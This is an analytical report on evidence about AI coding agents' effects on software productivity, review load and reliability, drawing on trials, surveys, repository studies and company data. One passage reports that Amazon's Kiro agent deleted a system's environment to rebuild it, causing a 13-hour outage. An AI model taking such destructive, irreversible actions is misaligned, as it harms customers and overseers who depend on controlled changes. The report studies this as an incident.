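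Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, found 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes in research on AI coding assistants. A typical study used about five. The researchers concluded that it was not yet feasible to average the effects statistically. Averaging the results in the table above would also be hard to interpret, because it would mix the minutes freelancers spent in 2022 with Microsoft's pull requests and the time experts spent on their own projects.

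### What developers believe

Surveys reach far more people than trials, and most of them report gains. DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, surveys software professionals every year. According to *Vibe Coding*, developers widely expected AI to make them more productive by the time of DORA's 2024 report, even though their organisations were delivering software more slowly and less reliably. In DORA's 2025 edition, more than 80% of respondents said that AI had made them more productive. In the 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 84% of developers used AI tools or planned to, but only about half reported a positive effect on their productivity.

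Neither percentage measures the size of a gain. If AI saved every developer 3% of their time and they all noticed, 100% would report an improvement. To compare developers' beliefs with the trial results, researchers need a survey question about how large the effect is.

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers that spring, a quarter of them software engineers. The median respondent said that AI made their tasks three times as fast. The median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. These answers can both be accurate if people use AI for tasks that would have been slow by hand but don't matter much, such as building a nonessential dashboard.

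These figures are far above the trials' results. The returning developers took 18% less time, which means they worked 1.2 times as fast. Part of the difference may be real, because the survey is more recent and the follow-up missed many of AI's biggest savings. The sample also probably leans towards enthusiasts, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part. METR looked closely at seven people who claimed at least tenfold gains on two or more of the value questions. It could see the public work of two of them, and judged that both were exaggerating.

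The respondents also estimated how much AI had helped them in March 2025, during METR's first trial. Their median answer was 1.3 times. The developers in that trial believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time, which would make them 1.25 times as fast, but their measured speed was 0.84 times their speed without AI. The survey answer is therefore much closer to what the trial's developers believed than to what Becker and colleagues measured. The respondents weren't necessarily wrong, since the survey covered different people and asked about value.

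The 39-percentage-point overestimate comes from the only field experiment METR knows of that compared belief and measurement in the same people, and developers do not always overrate AI. In the set exercise run by Peng and colleagues, Copilot users underestimated the tool's benefit. They estimated that it had made them 35% more productive, although it had cut their time by more than half.

In both trials, experience with the tool made little difference to the estimates. METR's developers expected to save 24% of their time before they started and believed at the end that they had saved 20%. In the Copilot trial, programmers who had only watched a one-minute video about the tool guessed 35%, the same as those who had just used it. People seem to have answered from a general impression that AI saves about a quarter or a third of the time. If so, the gap between estimated and actual savings depends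 mostly on how useful the tool is. For example, if METR's returning developers still believed they saved 20% during the follow-up and actually saved 18%, they would have been almost exactly right without having become any better at judging.

Wittig and colleagues found a similar pattern across the research. Results based on people's opinions were mostly positive, while objective and statistically tested results included many more neutral and negative ones. The two kinds of study often cover different tools and tasks, so the difference doesn't measure how wrong people's opinions are, but it is still a good reason not to accept a survey as proof that output has risen. Engineers are more reliable when they say that AI makes their work easier or more pleasant, because they don't have to imagine how long the task would have taken without it.

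### Teams, maintenance and parallel agents

Most of these trials compare individual developers, but teammates affect each other's output. Suppose ten developers each complete 20 pull requests a month, and five of them get an AI tool. Those five rise to 26 each, while the other five fall to 18 because they have to review the extra code. Comparing the two groups would show a gain of 44% (26 ÷ 18), but the team's total would have risen by only 10%, from 200 to 220. Researchers can reduce this problem by giving the tool to whole teams, as Microsoft did for 1,130 of the 1,746 developers in its trial. This review burden may also occur in practice. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found that code review held back the gains from agents at 718 firms, though their study did not use random assignment.

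Trials also end too early to measure maintenance. Peng and colleagues stopped timing when the tests passed, and METR's developers stopped after review. The company trials ran for two to eight months, after which everyone could use Copilot, leaving no comparison group. The students' trouble with their own code suggests that using an agent adds work later, when a person has to change the software again. METR could check for this in the tasks it has already assigned by measuring how long later changes to the same code take. But it would need to follow the projects for years, and by then the tools in the trial would be obsolete.

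A more basic problem is that time per task has no clear meaning when an engineer runs several agents at once. Suppose she would need an hour to do each of three tasks by hand. Instead she starts three agents at the same time, spends 20 minutes instructing and checking each one, and has all three results after an hour. Each task still took an hour from start to finish, but her own working time fell by two thirds, from three hours to one. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) notes that almost all studies cover one developer with one assistant, while Uber's engineers often run several agents.

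Session logs can also be used to estimate time savings roughly. METR (2026) had a language model read 5,305 Claude Code sessions by seven of its staff and estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI. Dividing these estimates by the time the staff actually spent gave time savings of about 1.5 to 13 times. METR's researcher regards these figures as a soft upper limit and thinks the true effect on productivity is much smaller. One reason may be that the staff gave Claude Code some work they would never have done by hand.

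Time per task is even less informative for background agents such as Uber's Minion, but a trial could still measure their effect on engineers. Uber could randomly choose which teams get scheduled maintenance by agents now and which get it six months later, much as the electronics manufacturer did with Copilot. It could then compare how much product work the two groups finish, counting the hours engineers spend reviewing the agents' pull requests. Engineers would keep the AI tools they already use, so refusals like those that spoiled METR's follow-up would be less likely.

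## Output data from companies and open repositories

Few companies assign AI tools at random, but most keep years of records on who merged which code and when. GitHub has similar records for millions of public projects. Researchers can use these records to study far more developers than any trial has included, but it is hard to work out what those developers would have produced without AI.

### Uber's Copilot study

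Uber made its own estimate of Copilot's effect before coding agents became common there. In the talk that DX published, Tibrewal said his team had measured how many AI suggestions each engineer saw in a week. About 8% of engineers saw far more than everyone else. These "power users" also merged more pull requests, and the team used difference-in-differences to estimate how much of the difference Copilot caused.

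The estimated gain was 19%. For example, if growth among other engineers suggested that power users would have merged 21 pull requests a month without Copilot, a 19% gain would mean they merged 25 with it.

The estimate is too high if the power users were already improving faster than their colleagues. If many of them were recent hires, they might have reached 23 pull requests a month without Copilot, and its effect would be only 9%. Researchers usually check this by comparing the two groups' growth before anyone had the tool. Tibrewal didn't say whether Uber had done so.

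The way Uber chose its power users may also have inflated the result. Copilot makes suggestions while an engineer types, so someone coding a large project sees more suggestions and merges more pull requests in the same weeks. A group chosen for seeing many suggestions will include people who were just busier than usual, and part of the measured gain would come from their workload rather than from Copilot.

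Even at face value, a 19% gain for 8% of engineers is small company-wide. If power users merged as many pull requests as the average engineer, Uber's total would rise by 1.5% (8% × 19%). If they merged twice as many, it would rise by 3%. Other engineers gained too. In a second analysis, junior and mid-level engineers gained the most, and the most senior engineers and managers also gained, but Tibrewal gave no percentages.

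The 19% figure measures the effect of having Copilot, so it is weak evidence about the agents behind Uber's 70% figure. It also counts pull requests, which the same team considers an unreliable measure of agents' work. But Tibrewal's warning that simple comparisons exaggerate the gain applies to Uber's newer numbers too. Krishnamurthy told investors in August 2026 that code output per engineer had doubled, but this was a before-and-after comparison, with no estimate of what engineers would have produced without agents.

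### Public code on GitHub

In the *Science* version of *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti and colleagues (2026) looked for the effect of AI in public Python code. They followed 100,097 US developers from 2019 to the end of 2024 and used the classifier described earlier to estimate how much of each developer's code AI wrote. They then compared each developer's commits in quarters with more and less AI-written code, adjusting for changes that affected all developers at once. Going from no AI-written functions to 29%, the US average at the end of 2024, was associated with a 3.6% rise in commits.

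Comparing developers with themselves controls for differences in talent, but not for changes in their circumstances. Someone who starts a new project may use more AI and also commit more often, even if the AI doesn't help. The earlier version of the paper acknowledged that its design was not ideal for establishing causation, but it included a useful check using data from the years before AI coding tools. Any code the classifier labeled "AI-written" in those years was a false positive, and these false positives did not predict how much developers produced.

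Classifier errors probably make the 3.6% estimate too low. If the classifier wrongly reports that a developer's AI share jumped from 10% to 30%, that developer's output won't change, and AI will look less useful than it is. When Daniotti and colleagues corrected for such errors, their estimates rose substantially.

The 29% is a share of functions and Uber's 70% is a share of pull requests, so it would be a mistake to scale the result up to a gain of about 9% for Uber (3.6% × 70 ÷ 29). The data also end before coding agents came into wide use.

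The earlier version cites two studies of Copilot's gradual roll-out that found similarly modest effects. One found about 6% more merged pull requests, and the other found 5.5% more commits. The second study also suggests that developers with Copilot shifted time from managerial tasks to coding, so some of their extra commits may have come from spending more hours on code rather than writing it faster.

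Demirer and colleagues found much larger effects with newer tools. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with another who had been similarly active exactly one year earlier. They used the earlier year because many apparent non-users in 2025 were probably using AI without leaving a trace in public code, so comparing adopters with them would have understated the tools' effect.

Between 21 and 30 weeks after adopting an interactive agent such as Claude Code, developers changed 741% more lines of code than before, relative to the matched group. They also made 109% more commits, opened 65% more pull requests and published 20% more releases. For autocomplete in 2022, the gains were 228% in lines, 36% in commits, 11% in pull requests and 10% in releases. With both kinds of tool, the gain shrank as the work got closer to a finished product. Demirer told MIT Sloan that some bottlenecks are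 technical, mechanical tasks that people still have to do because AI isn't good at them.

The 109% is an average of individual percentages, so it gives a lot of weight to people who write little code. A hobbyist who goes from one commit a month to three counts as a 200% gain. The gain was 217% among the least active quarter of developers, who made about 0.4 commits a week, and 62% among the most active quarter, who made about 21. Weighting the four quarters by their original output gives a rise of roughly 70% in total commits. Full-time engineers at a company like Uber are probably more like the most active group.

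People also tend to adopt a tool when they are about to do a lot of work. To estimate this effect, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to Docker, a non-AI program for packaging software. Its adopters made 23% more commits in the long run. Docker may itself save time, so 23% is an upper limit on the false gain the method could produce, and it is far below 109%.

Demirer and colleagues also compared their autocomplete result with the company trials that Cui and colleagues ran. They considered the two consistent, but the figures match only loosely. The trials found a 26% rise in pull requests and a 14% rise in commits, whereas Demirer and colleagues found an 11% rise in pull requests and a 36% rise in commits.

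The rise in releases is the result most relevant to finished software, but it is less certain than the other results. It covers only developers who had published releases shortly before adopting an agent, which excludes most of the sample. When the researchers analysed each tool separately, Claude Code users published 29% more releases, while users of GitHub's interactive agent and of OpenAI's Codex showed no clear change. The researchers can't tell whether Claude Code is a better tool or attracted better developers.

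Demirer and colleagues' data on app stores help explain why the extra apps haven't raised total use. Between 30,000 and 50,000 new iPhone apps launched each month before the spring of 2025, and about 100,000 launched in April 2026. Over 2025, the share that got at least ten ratings within three months fell from about 21% to 14%. The researchers conclude that the additional apps mostly aren't reaching users. But with that fall in share, a 50% rise in launches would be enough to keep the number of apps with ten ratings constant. Since launches at least doubled, that number may have grown a little.

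None of this covers software that companies write for internal use, which includes most of the code at Uber.

### Who gains most

Uber concluded that its junior and mid-level engineers gained the most from Copilot. Daniotti and colleagues found that on GitHub the whole gain came from experienced developers, whose commits rose by 6.2% when 29% of their code was written with AI. Early-career developers used AI for more of their code but showed no significant gain.

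Daniotti and colleagues suggest that senior developers are quicker to understand AI-written code and spot its mistakes. That doesn't explain Uber's result, but differences between the two groups of beginners might. Junior engineers at Uber have passed a job interview and have colleagues who review every change, while a newcomer to GitHub may be a student working alone. If supervision makes up for inexperience, juniors could gain at Uber without gaining on GitHub.

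Agents may benefit experienced developers more than autocomplete did. *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*, from the newsletter Research-Driven Engineering Leadership, describes a study by Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago. Developers with 6.6 more years of experience accepted 6% more of the code that Cursor's agent wrote, whereas with autocomplete, less experienced developers accept more. Experienced developers were also more likely to ask the agent for a plan before it wrote code. Accepting more code isn't the same as producing more, so this is only indirect evidence about who benefits.

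### Organisations that adopted Cursor's agent

*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) argues for measuring whole repositories instead of individuals, because agents now contribute entire features rather than helping one person type. Sarkar's study measured whole organisations, so its results also reflect any extra reviewing that agents create for colleagues.

Cursor released its agent in November 2024 and later made it the default way to generate code. Sarkar compared 24 organisations that were using Cursor with eight that weren't. After the agent became the default, weekly merges rose by 39% in the Cursor group relative to the others, and the share of merged changes that organisations later reverted did not change significantly.

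This is better evidence than a comparison of keen users with reluctant ones, because Cursor chose when to change the default, and the date didn't depend on how busy any one engineer was. But the organisations had chosen whether to use Cursor, and eight is a small comparison group. If one of the eight froze hiring and its merges fell by 40%, the group's average would drop by 5% and Cursor's effect would look larger.

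The 39% also isn't necessarily a gain per engineer. Only 76% of the people using the agent were software engineers, and designers each sent it about 75 messages a week. If some of those designers began merging code for the first time, an organisation's total would rise without any engineer working faster. That may still be a benefit, especially if designers can now fix small problems without waiting for an engineer.

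LeadDev's *New study suggests major productivity boost when using Cursor's coding agent* (2025) reports the 39% figure but also says that merges at the adopting organisations rose "by more than a quarter". It doesn't explain the difference, but the two numbers could both be right if merges fell at the eight organisations without Cursor. For example, a 26% rise in the first group and a 9% fall in the second would give a difference of about 38% (1.26 ÷ 0.91 ≈ 1.38), and more than a quarter of the measured effect would then come from the fall.

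Cursor has an obvious interest in the result. An event page for its *Developer Productivity Trends from 2025* presents the 39% figure as the company's own research and advertises a plan for customers to apply it. Cursor's president, Oskar Schulz, was more careful in comments LeadDev quotes, saying there was not yet a single definitive measure of AI's economic impact on software engineering.

### A day's work on OpenAI's Codex

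Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tried to measure the amount of work in each pull request instead of counting pull requests. It used the public repository for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, whose developers presumably have good access to AI tools. The data cover 7,524 merged pull requests from April 2025 to June 2026.

Epoch AI gave three AI models each pull request's description, its commit messages and a sample of the changed code. Each model estimated how many hours an experienced engineer would need to make the same change without AI, and Epoch AI took the middle estimate. It then divided those hours equally among the days on which the engineer made commits for that pull request. For each day, it added up the hours from all of an engineer's pull requests to estimate how much work without AI that day's output represented.

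The results below are for 41 core contributors. A working day is a day when one of them made commits that ended up in a merged pull request.

| Quarter | Working days | 12 hours of work or more | 24 hours of work or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 (from mid-April) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| July–September 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| October–December 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| January–March 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
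| April–June 2026 (to mid-June) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

Nobody can do 24 hours of unaided work in a normal working day, so a growing number of days with that much output suggests that AI is doing more of the work. Epoch AI's summary compares the 8% in the last quarter with 2% a year earlier, but that 2% is only two days out of 101. The later quarters are more convincing, since the share stayed around 1% for the second half of 2025 and then rose to 8% in six months.

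Demirer and colleagues found a similar acceleration with a different tool, Claude Code. Among its earliest adopters, the gain in commits rose sharply after Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Studies that end before then, including Sarkar's, may therefore understate the current effect of agents.

The estimated hours are much less certain than the trend. On a typical pull request, the highest of the three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest. If the true hours were double Epoch AI's estimates, days estimated at 12 hours would count as 24-hour days, and the share of such days in the last quarter would be 25% instead of 8%. The share would be below 8% if the true hours were half the estimates.

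The method builds on METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), which checked its AI estimates against only 34 tasks with known times. That check doesn't apply to Epoch AI's estimates, because METR's models were given full records of each session, while Epoch AI's were given only the finished change. METR also notes that people usually do work they specialise in, which takes them less time than it would take an average experienced engineer. Epoch AI partly addressed this by telling the models to imagine someone who already knew the codebase.

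Assigning hours to days by commit date can also make some days look longer than they were. An engineer who works on a change for three days and commits everything on the third would appear to have done all the work that day. This shouldn't affect the trend unless commit habits changed, but agents may well have changed them.

Epoch AI treats its results as an upper limit on the time saved, because engineers working without AI would have built less or built it differently. Even by this measure, the work done on 75% of working days in the last quarter would have taken less than 12 hours without AI.

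### Data from companies that sell analytics

Firms that sell software for tracking engineering teams have the largest datasets, and they benefit when managers worry about measuring AI. The most quoted figures come from one of these firms, Faros AI, which studied more than 10,000 developers on 1,255 teams in June 2025. Dubach (2026), in *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved*, summarises the results for teams with high AI adoption:

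- They merged 98% more pull requests.
- They completed 21% more tasks.
- Their pull requests were 154% larger.
- Review took 91% longer.
- Bugs rose by 9%.

DORA's organisation-wide delivery measures, such as how often a team deploys software and how long a change takes to reach users, stayed the same.

If teams merged 98% more pull requests for 21% more tasks, the average task took 64% more pull requests (1.98 ÷ 1.21 ≈ 1.64). If each pull request also contained 154% more code, the average task took about four times as much code as before. Engineers may have split up their work, taken on bigger tasks or done work that nobody had recorded as a task, or the agents may have written more code than necessary.

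With 98% more pull requests arriving and each taking 91% longer to review, about 3.8 times as many would be under review at once (1.98 × 1.91), because the average number under review equals the arrival rate multiplied by the time each one spends there. This assumes that Faros AI measured elapsed time, not the hours reviewers spent reading.

Delivery could have stayed flat because changes got stuck in review, or it could have risen too little to notice. The gains in tasks and pull requests are for teams with high adoption, while the delivery measures are for whole organisations. If a fifth of an organisation's teams delivered 20% more, the total would rise by 4%, which is easy to miss among ordinary monthly changes. Dubach doesn't say in the summary what Faros AI compared the high-adoption teams with. If it was other teams, the 98% could partly reflect which teams adopted AI first.

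*What 800 Companies Tell Us About AI-assisted Engineering*, by Jellyfish, another seller of engineering analytics, reports productivity gains of roughly 15% to 100% at organisations using Cursor, depending on how consistently their engineers use AI. As with Uber's power users, engineers who were already the most productive may simply use AI most. The report's most useful figures are on adoption, with AI involved in roughly 61% of pull requests across the industry and 95% for the median Cursor user. Uber's 70% would be slightly above the industry average if all these companies counted AI involvement the same way, but they probably don't.

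### From merged code to finished features

| Source | Tool or period | Comparison | Outcome | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, in DX | Copilot, before agents | Power users and their estimated output without Copilot | Pull requests per engineer | +19% |
| Daniotti and colleagues | AI tools up to 2024 | The same developers at 0% and 29% AI-written functions | Commits | +3.6% |
| Demirer and colleagues | Autocomplete, 2022 | Adopters and similar developers a year earlier | Commits | +36% |
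| | | | Pull requests | +11% |
| | | | Releases | +10% |
| Demirer and colleagues | Interactive agents, 2025 | Adopters and similar developers a year earlier | Commits | +109% |
| | | | Pull requests | +65% |
| | | | Releases | +20% |
| Sarkar, in Research-Driven Engineering Leadership | Cursor's agent | 24 organisations with Cursor and 8 without | Merges per week | +39% |
| He and colleagues | AI tools at one company | Users and non-users in the same months | Pull requests per developer | +46% |
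| Faros AI, in Dubach | AI tools up to mid-2025 | Teams with high AI adoption; baseline not given | Merged pull requests | +98% |
| | | | Completed tasks | +21% |
| | | | Delivery measures for whole organisations | No change |
| Epoch AI | AI tools at OpenAI, 2025–26 | The same repository over time | Days with 24 hours of unaided work or more | From 2% to 8% of days |

Commits and pull requests rise in every study that counts them, generally more with agents than with autocomplete. Selection effects are very unlikely to explain all of this, because the researchers used many different methods. Developers who use agents almost certainly merge more code than they otherwise would, although the randomised trials of agents were too small or too damaged to establish this.

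The size of the increase is less certain. Estimates range from 3.6% to 109%, partly because the tools improved and partly because the studies use different measures and cover different groups of people. The 39% and 46% estimates are the most relevant to a company with full-time engineers and agents, because both come from commercial organisations and compare them with others over the same period. Both may be out of date if the acceleration in early 2026 was widespread.

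Comparisons within a single study are more informative than those between studies because the people and the method stay the same. Demirer and colleagues found that interactive agents raised pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%. Faros AI found 98% more pull requests and 21% more tasks. In both cases, pull requests grew at least three times as much as releases or tasks, which are closer to a finished product. If the same ratio held at Uber, doubling pull requests would mean roughly 20% to 30% more finished work. That is a guess based on two datasets, neither of which includes Uber.

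Almost nobody has measured the value of the additional code. Daniotti and colleagues estimate that AI produces $23–38 billion of code a year in the United States, but they took 3.6% of what employers spend on coding work, assuming that 3.6% more commits are worth 3.6% more. Dubach cites a survey of nearly 6,000 executives that covered productivity more directly, in which over 80% of firms reported no effect from AI over the previous three years. That survey covered AI in general, and most of those three years came before coding agents were common.

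Companies could produce better output data from records they already have. Uber would have to link its pull requests to features, because a count of releases wouldn't help much. It deploys its services tens of thousands of times a week, often without any change a rider would notice. Tibrewal said Uber doesn't yet have records connecting a feature's original plan to its launch, so his team is trying to group related pull requests and experiments into features retrospectively.

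## Defects, review load and reliability after the merge

Most of these output data cover code only up to the merge. By then a pull request has passed its automated tests and someone has approved it, but neither is strong evidence that the code works. Tests check only the cases that somebody thought of. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to waive the cancellation fee when the driver is late, but the agent writes code that waives it when the rider is late. If the agent also writes the tests, they will probably check for the same wrong rule and pass.

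Approval can mean anything from a careful reading to a glance, and it doesn't always involve a person. Spotify merges most of its automated maintenance pull requests without a person approving them.

Acceptance rates have the same weakness. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Watanabe and colleagues in which projects merged 83.8% of 567 pull requests generated by Claude Code. Developers can discard an agent's worst attempts before they open a pull request, which raises the rate. Accepted changes also often need more work, as nearly half did in a study of Claude Code mentioned earlier.

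### Signals that come later

To judge quality, a company has to look at what happens to the code after the merge. Each of the usual signals can mislead.

| Signal | What it counts | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Revert rate | Share of merged pull requests that a later one undoes | Engineers may fix a fault without reverting, or revert working code that nobody wanted |
| Defects found in production | Faults that people discover after release | Somebody has to notice the fault and report it |
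| Churn | New lines that engineers rewrite or delete soon after the merge | Planned follow-up work looks the same as correcting mistakes |
| Complexity | A score for how hard the code is to follow | The total grows with the codebase |
| Incidents | Failures serious enough to need an urgent response | Traffic and hardware also cause failures, and companies set different thresholds |
| Time to repair | Average time from a failure to recovery | Many short failures lower the average |

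Reverts are easy to count, but a revert rate can overstate or understate defects. Spotify reports a 42% rollback rate in a blog post for Confidence, its product for running experiments. The company measures every change that reaches users and removes those that don't improve the product, so the 42% includes code that worked as intended. A revert rate also misses any fault that an engineer fixes with a small new change instead of undoing the original one.

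Production defects are easy to miss. *Are AI agents actually slowing us down?* (Orosz, 2026) describes a bug on Anthropic's Claude website that erased whatever users had typed before the page finished loading. It could affect every paying customer on every visit, but Anthropic fixed it only after Orosz complained in public. The site never went down, so a count of outages would not have included the bug.

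Average time to repair can improve while users are worse off. Suppose a company has one ten-hour outage in spring, then another ten-hour outage and nine one-hour outages in autumn. The average time to repair falls from 10 hours to 1.9, but total downtime rises from 10 hours to 19.

It also matters whether a company counts failures per change or in total. Suppose a team merges 1,000 changes a month and 1% of them cause an incident, for a total of 10 incidents. With agents, it merges 2,000 changes a month and 0.8% cause an incident. Each change is less likely to cause an incident, but the monthly total rises from 10 to 16. At Uber, where code changes cause more than half of all incidents, doubling the number of changes would raise total incidents by at least 50% if the same share of changes caused incidents.

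### Open-source projects that adopted Cursor

He et al. measured how projects' code changed in the months after developers adopted Cursor. (This is not the study of a mid-sized company described earlier, whose first author is also named He.) They searched GitHub for Cursor's configuration files and treated the date of a project's first such file as its adoption date. This gave them 806 projects with at least ten stars, GitHub's version of a bookmark. Most of the projects adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025, and the median project had three contributors.

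Researchers matched projects that had adopted Cursor with 1,380 projects that had not visibly adopted it but were similar in age, programming language and recent activity. They then used difference-in-differences to estimate how each outcome changed after adoption.

| Outcome | Average change after adoption | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Commits per month | +2.6% | No |
| Lines added per month | +28.6% | Yes |
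| Warnings from a code scanner | +30.3% | Yes |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7.0% | No |
| Total complexity | +41.6% | Yes |

Activity rose only briefly, which the averages don't show. Commits rose by 55% in the first month and 14.5% in the second, and projects added three to five times as many lines as usual in the first month. After two months, neither measure was clearly above normal. Warnings and complexity stayed high for the six months that He and colleagues followed.

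Both quality measures are totals for the whole codebase, so they rise when a project grows even if the new code is no worse than the old. He and colleagues therefore fitted a second model that allowed for each project's size and its recent pace of change. In that model, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings but still raised complexity by 9%. The extra warnings seem to come mostly from more code, while some of the extra complexity comes from how Cursor's users wrote the code.

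The second model also links greater complexity to slower work later. He et al. write that doubling complexity cuts the lines a project adds the next month by 64.5%, but their coefficient (−0.718, with both quantities on a logarithmic scale) implies a cut of about 39% (1 − 2^−0.718). With that coefficient, the 41.6% rise in complexity would reduce later output by about 22%.

That is a real drawback, but it is far too small to explain why the burst ended. In the same model, Cursor by itself nearly triples the lines added, and complexity would have to roughly quadruple to cancel that out. He et al. suspect that many developers became frustrated and stopped using the tool. The gain in speed persisted in months when a project's developers were still editing their Cursor configuration, but this is only weak support for the explanation, because developers are more likely to edit configuration files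 in months when they are busy anyway.

The results held in a subset of very active projects, although the effects were smaller. They may not hold at a company like Uber, where other engineers must review every change and the developers are employees, not volunteers who can drift away when they lose interest. The tools have also improved since early 2025. He et al. add that complexity scores were designed for code written by people, and may unfairly penalise code that is awkward to read but easy for a machine to check.

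### Bigger pull requests and longer waits

DX found that the median pull request across more than 400 companies grew from 44 lines in July 2025 to 72 in June 2026. DX says the size "nearly doubled", but it rose by 64%. The mid-sized company described earlier had a similar increase.

DX treats size as one measure of quality because longer changes are harder to review and leave more room for bugs. That is reasonable, but DX didn't count bugs, and the median pull request size is the same whether the extra lines are useful or not. If an agent adds 28 lines of useful tests to a 44-line change, the resulting 72-line pull request is probably safer than the original. If the agent instead takes 72 lines to do what an engineer would have done in 44, reviewers have more to read for no benefit.

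At Salesforce, code volume rose by about 30%, and Appajodu and Boyapati's *Scaling Code Reviews* reports that pull requests regularly exceeded 20 files and 1,000 lines. Reviews also took longer, as they did in the Faros AI data, where review time rose by 91%.

Uber has had a larger increase. Bond and Ketkar (2026) report in *Building uReview, Uber's Multi-Agent Code Review Engine* that its engineers got a first review within three hours in 2024 but waited nine by 2026. Uber's AI reviewer comments within minutes, so the nine hours must be the wait for a person. Bond blamed the number and size of pull requests and called code review the bottleneck. He didn't say whether the figures are averages or whether they include nights and weekends.

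The wait for review can triple even when the amount of review work grows by less. In a simple queue with random arrivals, the average wait is proportional to *u* ÷ (1 − *u*), where *u* is the share of reviewers' available time spent on reviews. If *u* rises from 40% to 67%, the work grows by two thirds, but the wait triples (2.0 ÷ 0.67). Uber's lines of code per engineer doubled in a year, and since engineers review each other's code, so did the number of lines to review per engineer.

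A long wait for review delays a change but doesn't make it worse. Quality suffers if reviewers under pressure approve code they haven't read properly. Uber could check whether this happens by comparing how often reviewers miss faults in busy and quiet weeks.

### Reliability at Spotify and Amazon

Spotify's monthly merged changes more than doubled as its engineers adopted AI, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). Spotify also had several failures in 2026 that users noticed. In *AI Changed How Spotify Builds*, Singer, the company's head of technology, attributes them to the pace of change inside and outside the company and says sloppy AI code was not a cause.

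On 24 June, video podcast episodes that normally appeared on Spotify within minutes took hours. A scheduled batch job was competing with new episodes for computing power, a recent improvement in video quality had increased the computing power each episode needed, and a scheduling bug had cut throughput by about 10%. None of these problems was large, but together they overloaded the system. The existing alarms also failed to alert engineers that episodes were waiting. Spotify fixed the scheduler, gave batch jobs a lower priority, added capacity and began monitoring the whole process from upload to publication.

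In another failure, an automated upgrade of a software library passed all of Spotify's checks and then broke in production. Spotify has since strengthened its safeguards and its ability to undo changes. It also now schedules automated changes for the working hours of the team that owns the code, so someone who knows the system is available if a change fails.

AI also affected reliability indirectly, because demand for it across the industry has made spare computing capacity scarce. When one of Spotify's regions fails, the company moves its traffic to another. Users previously didn't notice, but in 2026 they did because the other regions had less spare capacity. Spotify doubled its reserved capacity at the edge of its network after an incident in May, and now accepts that its less important services may not have enough capacity after it moves traffic between regions.

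Singer finds that small regressions build up in the mobile app over many releases, even though each release can look healthy. The app had gone through cycles of decline and repair for more than a decade, and faster development has shortened them. A revert rate would not show this gradual decline, because no single change is bad enough to undo.

Singer's explanation is plausible, and the June failure looks like an ordinary capacity-planning mistake. But he is defending his own department, and he gives no incident counts or failure rates that would show whether changes became riskier as their number doubled. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* is more critical. It reports that the newsletter stopped publishing its video podcast on Spotify after repeated failures to process episodes, and it blames Spotify for giving reliability a low priority.

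Amazon linked incidents to AI more directly in a briefing note for a meeting of its retail engineers. According to a Financial Times report that Orosz quotes, the note described a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. Amazon began requiring senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. The note didn't include the share of incidents that involved AI. If most of Amazon's changes were AI-assisted by then, many incidents would involve AI even if using it didn't change the risk.

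Amazon Web Services had a different kind of failure in December 2025. Engineers let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a system that customers use to calculate costs. The agent deleted the system's environment to rebuild it, and the service was down for 13 hours. Code review and revert rates are of little use here because the damage came from an action the agent took rather than from code it submitted.

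### Why the quality results differ

Other studies report less harm. Sarkar found no significant change in revert rates, and bugs rose by 9% in the Faros AI data.

Much of the disagreement arises because the researchers divided defect counts by different quantities. Merges rose by 39% in Sarkar's study, so an unchanged revert rate implies about 39% more reverts. In the Faros AI data, bugs rose by 9%, completed tasks by 21% and merged pull requests by 98%. If Faros AI counted all three on the same basis, bugs fell by about 45% per pull request and about 10% per completed task. A manager could use the same data to argue that AI code is safer or that customers now meet more bugs.

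The studies also cover different kinds of harm. A team usually reverts a bad change soon after it causes trouble, but complicated code may cause no problems until someone has to modify it a year later. A project can therefore have a stable revert rate while its code grows more complex. Many scanner warnings are false alarms or matters of style rather than bugs.

Review probably matters as well. Sarkar studied organisations, which can require a second engineer to review every change. In a project with three contributors, the person who prompted the agent may be the only one who reads the code it produces. If review explains the difference, large companies can avoid some of the damage that He and colleagues found, but only while their reviewers keep up with the volume of changes.

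### uReview, Uber's AI reviewer

Uber built uReview to catch problems in code before a human reviewer sees it. Choudhary and colleagues describe how it worked in August 2025. It skipped configuration files and generated code and passed the rest to three assistants, which looked for bugs, breaches of Uber's coding rules and security holes. Because language models produce many wrong or trivial comments, uReview used a second prompt to grade each one and discarded those with low scores. It also merged duplicates and removed types of comment that engineers tended to dislike, such as remarks about style.

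Engineers who rated uReview's comments marked 75% of them as useful, and developers addressed about 65% of all comments before merging. To calculate the second figure, Uber automatically reruns uReview five times on the final code and counts a comment as addressed if none of the runs produces a similar one. This method is practical for thousands of changes a day, but it also counts a comment as addressed when an engineer rewrites the code for some other reason.

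Choudhary and colleagues say that uReview does much better than human reviewers, and their evidence is that only 51% of human comments pointed out something the code's author considered a bug and fixed in the same change. This comparison is unfair to the humans, because a uReview comment counted if it stopped recurring, whether or not the author saw a bug. Human reviewers also ask questions and suggest better designs, while uReview filters out most comments that authors would be likely to ignore.

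The more serious limitation is that neither percentage reflects the bugs uReview misses. Suppose a change contains 20 bugs and uReview posts ten comments, eight of them correct. Its precision, the share of comments that are correct, is 80%, but its recall, the share of bugs it finds, is 40%. A tool that posts only its most confident comments can have a high addressed rate and still miss most bugs.

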